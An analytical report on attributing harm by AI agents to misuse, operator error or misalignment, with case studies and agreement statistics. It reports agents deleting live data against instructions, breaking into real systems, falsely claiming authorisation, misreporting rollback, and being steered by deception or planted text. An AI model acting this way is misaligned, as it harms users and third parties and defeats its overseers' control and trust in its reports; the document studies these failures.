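# How reliably analysts can attribute harm by AI agents to misuse, operator error or misalignment

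## What does it mean to attribute an agent's harm to misuse, operator error or misalignment?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use and acts on the results. A person has to act on a chatbot's advice, whereas an agent can run a command, send an email or make a payment itself. Attributing harm by an agent means choosing among explanations for it. The usual ones are that a person meant the harm (misuse), that the people running the agent made a mistake (operator error), or that the agent departed from what those people wanted (misalignment). There are now many incidents to attribute. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gathered 253 agent incidents that first became public between January 2025 and October 2026.

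### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, spent nine days making an application on Replit. Replit is an online platform where users describe what they want in plain language and an agent writes the code. On the ninth day Lemkin found that the agent had deleted his production database, which held live records. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

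Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. It is unclear how often he repeated the order and what his warnings were about. In SaaStr's account, eleven warnings in capital letters were about code changes during the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), the same figure of eleven follows a passage about a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

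When asked about the deletion, the agent produced messages stating that it had run commands without permission, that it had "panicked" at empty query results, and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not bring the data back. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded, "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). He announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he also said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that Replit was then using a single database for preview, testing and production, and that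 Lemkin called the application a demo, though the data were real and he had lost about 100 hours of work.

An analyst with these accounts in hand can defend at least three explanations.

One reading is that the agent broke an explicit instruction, since Lemkin told it to change nothing and it ran destructive commands. The instruction and the deletion support this reading, and the agent's confession adds very little. A language model asked for its reasons will generate a plausible one, and this one was generating false statements about rollback in the same exchange. The word "panicked" in its output is not an observation of what happened inside it.

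Another explanation is that Replit let development work reach live data. An instruction to freeze changes works only as long as the model follows it, and two days after the first reports Lemkin concluded that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a platform. If the development and live databases had been separate, the agent could have disobeyed the freeze in the same way and destroyed only test records. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use a development database and the published application uses another. Wang and colleagues later reconstructed the incident and also chose the shared database as the cause to test.

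Another possible explanation is that Lemkin relied on an unsafe set-up. By his own account, the agent had spent the previous day inventing data and test reports, yet he kept using it while it had access to live records. SaaStr partly concedes this in its account ("Our fault?") but explains that the team never imagined the preview and development databases would be the same. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim. His failure to check helps explain how long he believed the data were gone, but not why the agent deleted them. In his defence, Replit advertised itself as the safest place for vibe coding.

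All of these explanations could be true of a single event, so an analyst who must pick one is deciding which true explanation to record.

### Users, operators, developers and the three labels

The user is the person who gives the agent its task. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, including its permissions. The developer is the organisation that trained the model or built the agent product. Replit built the product and decided which database the agent could access, so it was both developer and operator. Lemkin was the user, but he also ran the project day to day, so one could fairly call him an operator too. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that one entity sometimes fills several of these roles.

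Misuse is harm that a person deliberately used the agent to cause. Nobody has suggested that Lemkin wanted his database deleted, so this label does not apply to the Replit case.

Operator error is harm that nobody intended, caused by a mistake in instructing, configuring or supervising the agent. The term covers both Replit's use of a shared database and Lemkin's decision to keep trusting the agent, so two analysts can both write "operator error" and blame different people.

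Harm counts as misalignment if it arose because the agent acted against what its user, operator or developer wanted, although it could have done otherwise. The last condition excludes agents that were not capable of doing the job. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves "misalignment" for cases where the system *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent, and uses "mistake" for cases where the system did not know that its outputs would lead to such harm. It uses "know" very broadly, to include even a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct. Under these definitions, the Replit deletion was misalignment if the model had registered, when it issued the commands, that these were live records nobody wanted deleted, and a mistake if it had not. Neither Lemkin's account nor Masad's establishes which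 it was.

Shah and colleagues also warn that their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They grouped risks by the defences that work against them, with one set of measures for hostile users and another for hostile models. Categories made for choosing defences in advance won't necessarily sort past events cleanly, and analysts who use them to do so are going beyond what Shah and colleagues claimed for them.

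*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study by two criminologists of incidents at AI laboratories, objects to "misalignment" as the developer's word. It argues that the term confines the analysis to the developer and hides the platforms, registries and victims whose safeguards also failed.

Even when defined broadly, the three labels don't cover every case. The largest gap is harm caused by an agent's lack of ability or knowledge. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and overloads it. Nobody wanted the outage, and the agent wasn't defying anyone. An analyst can still call this operator error on the grounds that someone should not have put the agent in charge, but the same reasoning would make every machine failure an operator error.

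Attacks by outsiders also fit these categories badly. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. This meets the definition of misuse, because somebody sought harm by means of the agent, but the user is the victim, and locking out malicious users would not have helped. Faults in the surrounding infrastructure are another poor fit, such as a failed backup that makes a recoverable deletion permanent. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 public disclosures, that "Agent failures are system failures", meaning that a model's behaviour does damage only in combination with credentials, tools and the authority that people have delegated to it.

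### Three questions that run together

"What caused it?" can be a request for any of three things.

An analyst attributing harm may be asking what contributed to it. The answer is a list of causal factors, which can be long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts such factors into system factors (such as weak input filtering), contextual factors (such as the tools the agent can use and the pages it reads) and cognitive errors, in which the agent fails to understand information or decide well. In this account, the cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the incident but arises because of the system and its context. For the Replit incident, two analysts could agree on the whole list, which would include the agent's response to empty query results, its direct access to live data and the documentation it lacked.

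Attribution may instead mean naming one contributor as the cause, which requires a rule for choosing among those listed. Where a report gives several causes, Wang and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision. This rule is clear and two people can apply it consistently, but it makes them more likely to name the agent. If the rule were to name the factor an engineer could most easily have removed, they would be more likely to name the shared database in the Replit incident. The facts of the incident do not show which rule is better.

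Attributing harm can also mean deciding who should pay. Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish the duty to prevent future harm from blame and from legal liability, and the Replit case shows why this is useful. According to heise online, Lemkin was to receive compensation. A company may pay because it was at fault, because a contract obliges it or because the publicity is bad, so the payment is little evidence of the cause. The repair is also limited evidence. By separating the databases, Replit showed that their connection had contributed to the loss, but not that it was the only cause, since the loss would also have been prevented if the agent had obeyed the freeze.

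### Agreement is not truth

Reliability is the extent to which independent analysts give the same incident the same label, while validity is whether that label is true. A case from October 2026 shows how much the two can differ.

The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. TV4's programme director also pointed to a failed backup. Two careful analysts who coded the incident on the day of the first story would both have recorded a deletion by an AI agent. If TV4's finding is right, they would have agreed with each other and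 both been wrong, because they relied on the same mistaken source.

Disagreement between analysts limits how accurate their labels can be, but agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate. Suppose that two analysts label 100 incidents, that each incident has one true label, and that they differ on 30. At least one analyst is wrong about each of those 30, so at least 30 of their 200 labels are wrong and their average accuracy is at most 85%. If they had agreed on all 100, their accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 100%. The Replit case casts some doubt on even the 85% limit, because the calculation assumes that each incident has one true label.

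### How existing schemes divide the ground

Hoffmann's study started from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and then tested the resulting categories on a random sample of 200. It arrives at six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional:

- **Harm by design:** the developer built the system for a harmful purpose.
- **AI misuse:** someone uses a system for harm against its developer's intentions.
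- **Attacks on AI systems:** a cyberattack causes the system's harmful behaviour.

The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failures:** the system errs, malfunctions or shows bias.
- **Failures of human oversight:** a team of human and machine fails together.
- **Integration harm:** deployment in a particular setting has harmful consequences that nobody intended.

Hoffmann acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once and that intent is a spectrum that includes negligence and recklessness. Outsiders rarely see the decisions that would show where a case falls on that spectrum, so Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default will make analysts more consistent, but its accuracy depends on how many borderline cases were in fact deliberate.

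The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository has three separate fields where CSET has one. *Entity* records whether an AI, a human or something else was the main cause. *Intent* records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. *Timing* records whether the problem arose before or after deployment. Each field also has an "other" value for unclear cases. Entity and intent record how a risk "is presented", so a correctly applied label can still repeat a news story's mistake. The two schemes correspond roughly to the categories above as follows:

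| What happened | Nearest CSET mechanism | Nearest MIT labels |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI misuse | Human, intentional |
| Operator error | Failure of human oversight, or integration harm | Human, unintentional |
| Misalignment | AI failure | AI, with intent open to argument |
| Plain incapacity | AI failure | AI, unintentional |
| Attack by an outsider | Attack on an AI system | Human, intentional |

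Neither CSET's six mechanisms nor MIT's three causal fields distinguish misalignment from other causes of harm. CSET's "AI failures" would include both an agent that ignored a freeze and one that could not tell which database was live, and MIT's intent field does not specify whose goal counts. The MIT repository does have a category for AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, but it is in a second taxonomy that sorts risks by domain.

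Two public records of the Replit incident classify its cause differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has machine-assigned MIT labels that describe the cause as AI, unintentional and post-deployment, and the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness". That label attributes the harm to incapacity, which is neither misalignment nor operator error. The classifier chose it even though the same domain taxonomy has a category for AI that pursues its own goals. The OECD incident monitor's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) includes an AI-generated rationale that gives "malfunction and misuse" as the cause, though "misuse" here cannot mean that anyone sought the harm. The OECD record also wrongly lists the data loss as permanent.

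### What depends on the label

The right fix depends on what caused the harm. Wang and colleagues point out that a deletion can come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and that each needs a different repair. Hoffmann makes the same argument about mechanisms: security practices can reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about integration harm, and performance testing won't fix poor human oversight. Replit avoided choosing between repairs by changing several things at once, which is sensible engineering but doesn't establish the cause.

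Statistics also depend on the labelling rule. Using machine labelling under the MIT scheme, the AI Incident Database attributes 699 incidents to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to neither. The AI share, about 71%, would fall if the rule attributed cases like Replit's to humans because a person had configured the access, even though the incidents would be the same. Readers could therefore be misled if they took 71% as the share of recorded harm that AI systems cause.

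Legal duties can also depend on the attribution, though how much varies from law to law. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the statutes. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and bases the reporting deadline on the harm too. California's SB 53 also considers the model's behaviour. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident can qualify without any injury if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Replit's agent fell far short of that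 threshold, but Lemkin called its false statements lies, while Replit's chief executive pointed to missing documentation. Under a statute worded like California's, a disagreement of that kind can determine whether anyone has to file a report.

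## Why do the three categories overlap when an agent chooses its own steps?

To label an incident, an analyst has to establish who wanted the harm, what people had authorised, who chose the harmful step, and who could have seen the danger. With a simple tool, these facts usually all concern the same person. Someone who types a command to delete a folder chose the folder, knew whether they were allowed to delete it, and could have read its name first. The deletion is misuse if they wanted to destroy someone's data, and an error if they mistook the folder for another.

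With an agent, the four facts can involve different parties. The user states a goal, someone else may set the permissions, a company trains the model, and the model picks the steps. Misuse depends mostly on who wanted the harm, and operator error on who could have foreseen the danger and what they allowed anyway. Misalignment depends on who chose the step and whether it went against what someone wanted. Because the labels depend on different facts, two of them can be true of the same incident, and sometimes all three are.

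Authorisation causes the most trouble because the word can mean either access or permission. A system's settings may let an agent do something that no person approved.

### Five incidents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. They succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies chose the targets, told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless.

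In this case it is clear who wanted the harm, but people and the agent both chose the steps. Anthropic estimates in its full report that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one sequence the report describes, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

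Anthropic treats the campaign as misuse, and that label seems hard to avoid. It is less clear whether the campaign was also an alignment failure. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but Claude did it. The deception partly excuses this, but how much depends on what information the model had as the campaign went on. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic published no hard technical data that others could investigate, as the security blog mbgsec (2025) complained.

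Nobody wanted the outage that hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in December 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, work on a problem, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It added that the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of AWS's 39 regions.

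These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers running them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment but not why it did, and Amazon did not say in its statement who or what chose the deletion.

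Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. This is a good reason to think the permission was dangerous. But ruling out the agent's choice as a cause would require showing that an engineer with the same permission would also have deleted the environment, and Amazon hasn't tried to show that. The Stack, citing the Financial Times, quotes a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention. If that's right, people could have foreseen the danger, which strengthens the case for operator error, but Kiro's choice is still part of the explanation.

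The third case is a group of incidents that Anthropic has labelled twice. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude models to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration in an environment built by a partner, Irregular, had left the internet open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had trained the models, set the task and run the tests with Irregular, so it was developer, user and operator at once.

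In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). It argued that the models had no reason to expect internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that added a fourth incident and called the models' conduct misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and recklessness, in which it pursues its task even when this could cause harm.

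The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate instances of the same model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

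That is decent evidence that Mythos 5 was able to recognize the danger, but it doesn't establish that it did. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its attempts to read the model's internal activity gave only weak hints of unstated doubt. Anthropic also conceded that its July claims about Claude's beliefs were too strong, given that they were based on Claude's own statements.

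The other runs differ enough to need their own labels. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated access as permission and attacked anyway, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether it had authorisation, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that it had none. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a misconfigured command kept the session running. It tried to give up seven more times, and eventually broke into a third party's machine. Operator error explains much more of that run than of the Mythos 5 case.

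Anthropic thinks none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. That may well be true, but Mythos 5 has also overstepped without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

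In the fourth incident, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw personal-assistant agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, this approach had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of its conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer to stop it herself.

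Yue had given the agent the ability to delete her emails but not permission to do so. Once the instruction withholding permission was gone from the agent's working record, the agent could no longer follow it, so the first deletions look more like a design fault than defiance. Her later messages matter more, because if they reached the model while it was still deleting, it ignored a new order to stop. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) calls the event a malfunction in which the agent ignored a safety rule, without separating the first deletions from any that followed her later messages. An analyst could also fault Yue for relying on a trial with a small inbox, though she had taken some care. She told another user, in an exchange quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that she had removed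 every "be proactive" instruction she could find but hadn't worked out whether she had missed one.

In the last incident, someone with no right to the money sent a message to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which relayed it to an agent that controlled a digital wallet, and the agent moved the funds. The outsider intended the harm, and the people whose agents carried it out presumably did not, but someone had set up an agent that would move money in response to text from a stranger. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident and found that none of the five current models in their main runs repeated the mistake, while a small older model, Llama-3.1-8B, did. The original failure may therefore have had as much to do with the model's ability as with disobedience.

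Researchers don't agree on where such cases belong. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) divides harm by the operator's intent, so it classes harm by an agent that obeys planted text as unintentional. The same case is misuse if the test is whether anyone sought the harm. Dividing by the operator's intent would make less sense for counting crimes, but it suits the paper's purpose of tracing an agent to the account behind it, because only a malicious operator will try to evade the tracing.

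### Three rules for choosing one cause

Analysts who must record a single cause could pick the step nearest the harm, the earliest breach of a norm, or the factor that would have been easiest to fix. The table applies each rule to the five incidents, using the broad definition of misalignment.

| Incident | Step nearest the harm | Earliest breach of a norm | Factor easiest to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
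| Espionage campaign | Misalignment: the agent broke in, against its developer's wishes | Misuse: people set out to steal data | Misuse: the developer could ban the accounts |
| AWS outage | Misalignment: the agent deleted the environment | Operator error: someone made the permissions too broad | Operator error: require a second approval |
| Claude security tests | Misalignment: the models attacked real systems | Operator error: the testers left the internet open | Operator error: seal the environment |
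| OpenClaw deletions | Misalignment: the agent deleted emails without approval | Misalignment: the same act | Operator error: make deletion need a confirmation |
| Grok and the wallet | Misalignment: an agent moved the funds | Misuse: an outsider planted the message | Operator error: limit who can trigger a payment |

In every row, the label changes with the rule used to pick a cause, and the wallet case gets all three labels. The columns are more worrying, because two of the rules give almost the same label whatever the incident. Picking the nearest step yields misalignment in all five incidents because an agent acted last, or nearly last, in each one. A rule that gives the same label to a spy campaign and an overfull inbox is almost useless to an analyst. Picking the easiest fix yields operator error in four of the five, mainly because permissions are easier to change than models. Anthropic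 looked through its training for a root cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and couldn't find a definitive one, whereas closing an internet connection is routine.

Several cells are open to argument. In the espionage campaign, a person approved the final selection of stolen data, so an analyst who counts an approval as a step could write "misuse" in the first column. "Misalignment" fits Kiro and OpenClaw only if they could have done otherwise. If they couldn't, the right description is incapacity. Which breach came first depends on which norms the analyst recognises. The wallet's owner must have given an agent payment powers before the outsider's message could work, so if there was a norm against doing that, the owner broke it first and the label becomes operator error. Likewise, Yue made the first mistake if people ought to test such an agent on a full-sized inbox before trusting it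 with a real one. Where nobody has written the norm down, two careful analysts can follow this rule and choose different labels.

Wang and colleagues use a version of the nearest-step rule, but they avoid the problem of identical answers by dividing agents' conduct into narrower causes, such as acting on the wrong target, following untrusted text or breaking an explicit instruction. Their tie-breaking rules still affect the result. "Unchecked authority" means that the agent took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require, and labellers may choose it only when no other cause fits. It accounts for 27 of the 199 incidents that qualified for rebuilding. If labellers had considered it first, the number would almost certainly be higher, and the catalogue would look more like a record of badly set permissions.

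The codebook also has a category for agents that did what a malicious owner wanted. Wang and colleagues leave these cases out of their reconstructions because they think the agent made no harmful decision. That description fits an agent that follows a short list of orders, but it is odd for one that carried out most of a spying campaign.

Security professionals tend to favor the easiest fix. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos described an earlier break-in by OpenAI's test agents as mainly a containment problem, and his *When AI doesn't know the target is real* draws the same lesson from the Claude tests. Focusing on containment is reasonable for people who control networks but not models, though it is a weaker explanation of why the models acted as they did.

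Anthropic's September assessment implicitly combines the rules. It calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" of the incidents, although "proximate" ordinarily means nearest and the models' own actions came later, closer to the harm. It describes those actions as a second failure that the error exposed.

### Whose wishes count

Even with a fixed rule, cases move between categories when the definition of misalignment changes.

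Misalignment can be defined by the user's wishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention". METR grades each by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope and by what it did to avoid detection. On this definition, the espionage campaign isn't misalignment, because Claude did what its users wanted. The OpenClaw deletions clearly went against the user's wishes, but the lost instruction makes it doubtful that the agent overstepped knowingly, at least before the stop messages.

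If misalignment means acting against the developer's wishes, the espionage campaign counts as misalignment, since Anthropic wanted Claude to refuse. Google DeepMind's narrower definition requires the system to cause harm knowingly, so it would probably exclude the campaign for as long as the deception worked. The choice between user and developer hardly matters for the AWS outage, because Amazon both built Kiro and employed the engineer who was using it, and it wanted the same thing in both roles.

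In July, Anthropic cited the fact that no model was "pursuing a goal of its own" in support of a more operational explanation. Its September assessment again found no goals beyond the assigned task, but counted reckless pursuit of that task as misalignment. The change came partly from new evidence about the models' reasoning and partly from a definition under which a model can be misaligned even when it is only trying to complete its task.

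A good argument for this wider definition is that an agent can behave unacceptably without a hidden agenda. Most people would object to someone driving at twice the speed limit to deliver a parcel, even if the driver had no goal beyond the delivery. If misalignment required a hidden agenda, the term would not cover an agent that attacks strangers' computers to finish an exercise. But many ordinary accidents also happen in pursuit of a task, so to separate recklessness from an honest mistake, an analyst has to decide how much the agent needs to have noticed.

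The number of harmful sessions that could count as reckless depends on what an analyst takes as noticing the hazard. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions by two current models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had read something that showed the hazard before it did the damage. In 15, it quoted that evidence without treating it as a risk. The agent never named the hazard in its own text before acting.

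The problem remains even when analysts have more access to the model. Anthropic had full transcripts and could question and rerun the models, but it reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning.

### Recording several causes and ranking none

The obvious reply is that analysts should stop choosing. They could record every cause that contributed and call none of them the main one.

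An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. They took 208 harmful sessions, cut each one at the first harmful step, and let the same model choose that step again after changing one thing, such as adding a warning or removing the request that led to it. They counted a change as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. They found at least one cause in 118 sessions and two or more in 62. An analyst who had to name only one cause would therefore have left out another in just over half of the sessions where the test found any.

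Analysts also cannot always divide the responsibility into shares. The Claude tests would not have harmed any outside system if they had run in a sealed environment, and the later attacks would not have happened if the models had stopped when evidence suggested they were not in a simulation. Both failures were necessary for those attacks, so it makes little sense to attribute 60% of the harm to the configuration and 40% to the model. Anthropic now accepts both descriptions. TechSpot quotes it as calling the incidents a "failure of operational security" and saying that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

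A list of implicated systems needs a rule for what to leave out, because a list of everything involved is hard to dispute but of little use to anyone deciding what to repair. The AI Incident Database entry for the Claude tests lists Mythos 5, large language models in general, and the Python Package Index, the public repository where Mythos 5 published its package. The repository was involved, but its own security systems removed the package within about an hour.

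Listing causes also fails to settle the disputes that matter most. Amazon denies that AI was the cause of the outage at all, so an analyst would still have to decide whether Kiro's choice belongs on the list. Someone will also eventually need a single label, to compile statistics or decide which team gets the money for repairs. If the original analyst hasn't ranked the causes, that person will apply their own rule, possibly without noticing, and will know less about the incident than the analyst did.

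Recording several causes is still better than recording one, if the analyst also records the four facts. Readers can then apply whichever rule suits their purpose and see how the label changes. Without those facts, a list of causes can be as ambiguous as a single label. If the entry for the wallet case read "misuse, operator error", an investigator could not tell from it whether the person who wanted the money was the agent's owner or a stranger, and would need to find out before locking anyone out.

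## How is agreement between analysts measured?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of incidents to which two analysts gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but it does not correct for agreement by chance. If nearly every incident in a catalogue is an accident, two analysts who write "operator error" every time without reading the reports will look almost perfectly reliable.

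Cohen's kappa (κ), which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each analyst assigned labels at random, using each category as often as they actually did. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when analysts agree less often than expected by chance.

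### A worked example

Suppose that analysts A and B each label the same 100 incidents. The numbers are invented.

| | B: misuse | B: operator error | B: misalignment | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: misuse** | 20 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| **A: operator error** | 4 | 30 | 11 | 45 |
| **A: misalignment** | 1 | 9 | 20 | 30 |
| **B's total** | 25 | 42 | 33 | 100 |

The two analysts agree on the 20, 30 and 20 incidents along the diagonal, so p_o is 0.70. By chance, both would write "misuse" for 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of incidents. The same calculation gives about 19% for operator error and 10% for misalignment, and the three add up to a p_e of about 0.35. κ is therefore (0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.54.

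A hundred incidents give only a rough estimate of this figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.68, using the standard error formula in the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*.

The κ of 0.54 also doesn't show which categories the analysts disagree about, but merging two categories and recalculating can help identify them. Merging operator error and misalignment into a single category, "not misuse", raises agreement to 90% and κ to about 0.73. Merging can never lower percent agreement, but it can lower κ, because chance agreement goes up too. κ would fall to 0.47 if misuse were merged with operator error instead, and to 0.45 if misuse were merged with misalignment. According to the University of York page, κ tends to rise when raters confuse the merged categories with each other, and to fall when their errors have no such pattern.

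So these analysts are fairly good at telling whether someone meant harm, but much worse at telling operator error from misalignment, which accounts for 20 of their 30 disagreements. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) applies the same technique to two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, combining neighbouring diagnoses step by step to locate the disagreement. Merging categories helps locate a disagreement but doesn't resolve it, so the 0.73 doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to repair the permissions or retrain the model.

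### More than two analysts

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends Cohen's kappa from two raters to many. For each incident, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. If three of five analysts write "operator error" and two write "misalignment", four of the ten pairs agree, so the incident scores 0.4. The average over all incidents replaces p_o, and p_e comes from how often the whole group used each category. The method ignores who gave which label, so different people can label different incidents, as long as each incident gets the same number of labels. The University of York page describes a study in which ten raters classified 40 statements from family discussions as "adult", "parent" or "child", with a kappa of 0.43.

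Krippendorff's alpha can also be calculated with missing labels, which is useful when few volunteers finish labelling a catalogue. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can give more weight to some disagreements than others. On the invented table, where no labels are missing and all disagreements count equally, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also come to 0.54.

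Giving larger disagreements more weight makes sense for ordered categories, such as levels of harm severity, but the result depends heavily on the weights chosen. In an example on the University of York page, doctors and health visitors rated the health of 366 patients on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.13 when all disagreements counted equally, 0.23 when the penalty grew in proportion to the distance between ratings, and 0.35 when it grew with the square of the distance. Researchers should fix the weights before they see the data. Misuse, operator error and misalignment have no natural order, so any weights for them would need separate justification.

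In their basic form, these measures don't suit analysts who record several causes for one incident. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2025) generalises Fleiss' kappa to cover that case. It also recommends checking how much each category contributes to the overall figure, because a good figure can hide a category on which raters barely agree.

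### When one category dominates

κ can vary widely with how common misuse is among the incidents, even if the analysts' accuracy stays the same. Suppose that two analysts each decide correctly whether an incident was misuse 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 82% of incidents however common misuse is. If half the incidents are misuse, κ is 0.64. If only a tenth are, κ falls to 0.39, because both analysts usually answer "not misuse" and would agree about 70% of the time by chance.

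Wang and colleagues asked an AI model, GPT-5.6-luna, to relabel the 72 incidents in their catalogue that had caused harm in the wild, without showing it the existing labels. The model's labels matched the existing ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents (92%) and on the root cause in 55 (76%). Yet κ was slightly lower for the attacker label (0.68) than for the root cause (0.70).

Of the 72 incidents, 62 had no attacker, so a labeller who wrote "no attacker" every time would have matched 86% of the labels and earned a κ of zero. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement was about 74% for the attacker and 21% for the root cause, which has eleven possible values, none of them dominant. The model's agreement was about 92% on the attacker and 76% on the root cause. It therefore gained 18 of the 26 percentage points available above chance on the attacker and 55 of the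 79 available on the root cause, and the κ values were similar, at 0.68 and 0.70. The difference between them is meaningless with so few incidents, because the 95% interval for the attacker κ alone runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.92.

This makes it risky to compare κ between catalogues. It also means that researchers who oversample a rare category to get enough cases to study will report a higher κ than the same analysts would achieve on the whole catalogue.

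### An objection to κ, and some replies

Feinstein and Cicchetti objected in 1990 that κ behaves paradoxically in two ways. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both. In the first, two pairs of raters each agree on 85% of cases, but κ is 0.70 for the pair whose cases divide about evenly between two categories and 0.32 for the pair whose cases fall mostly into one.

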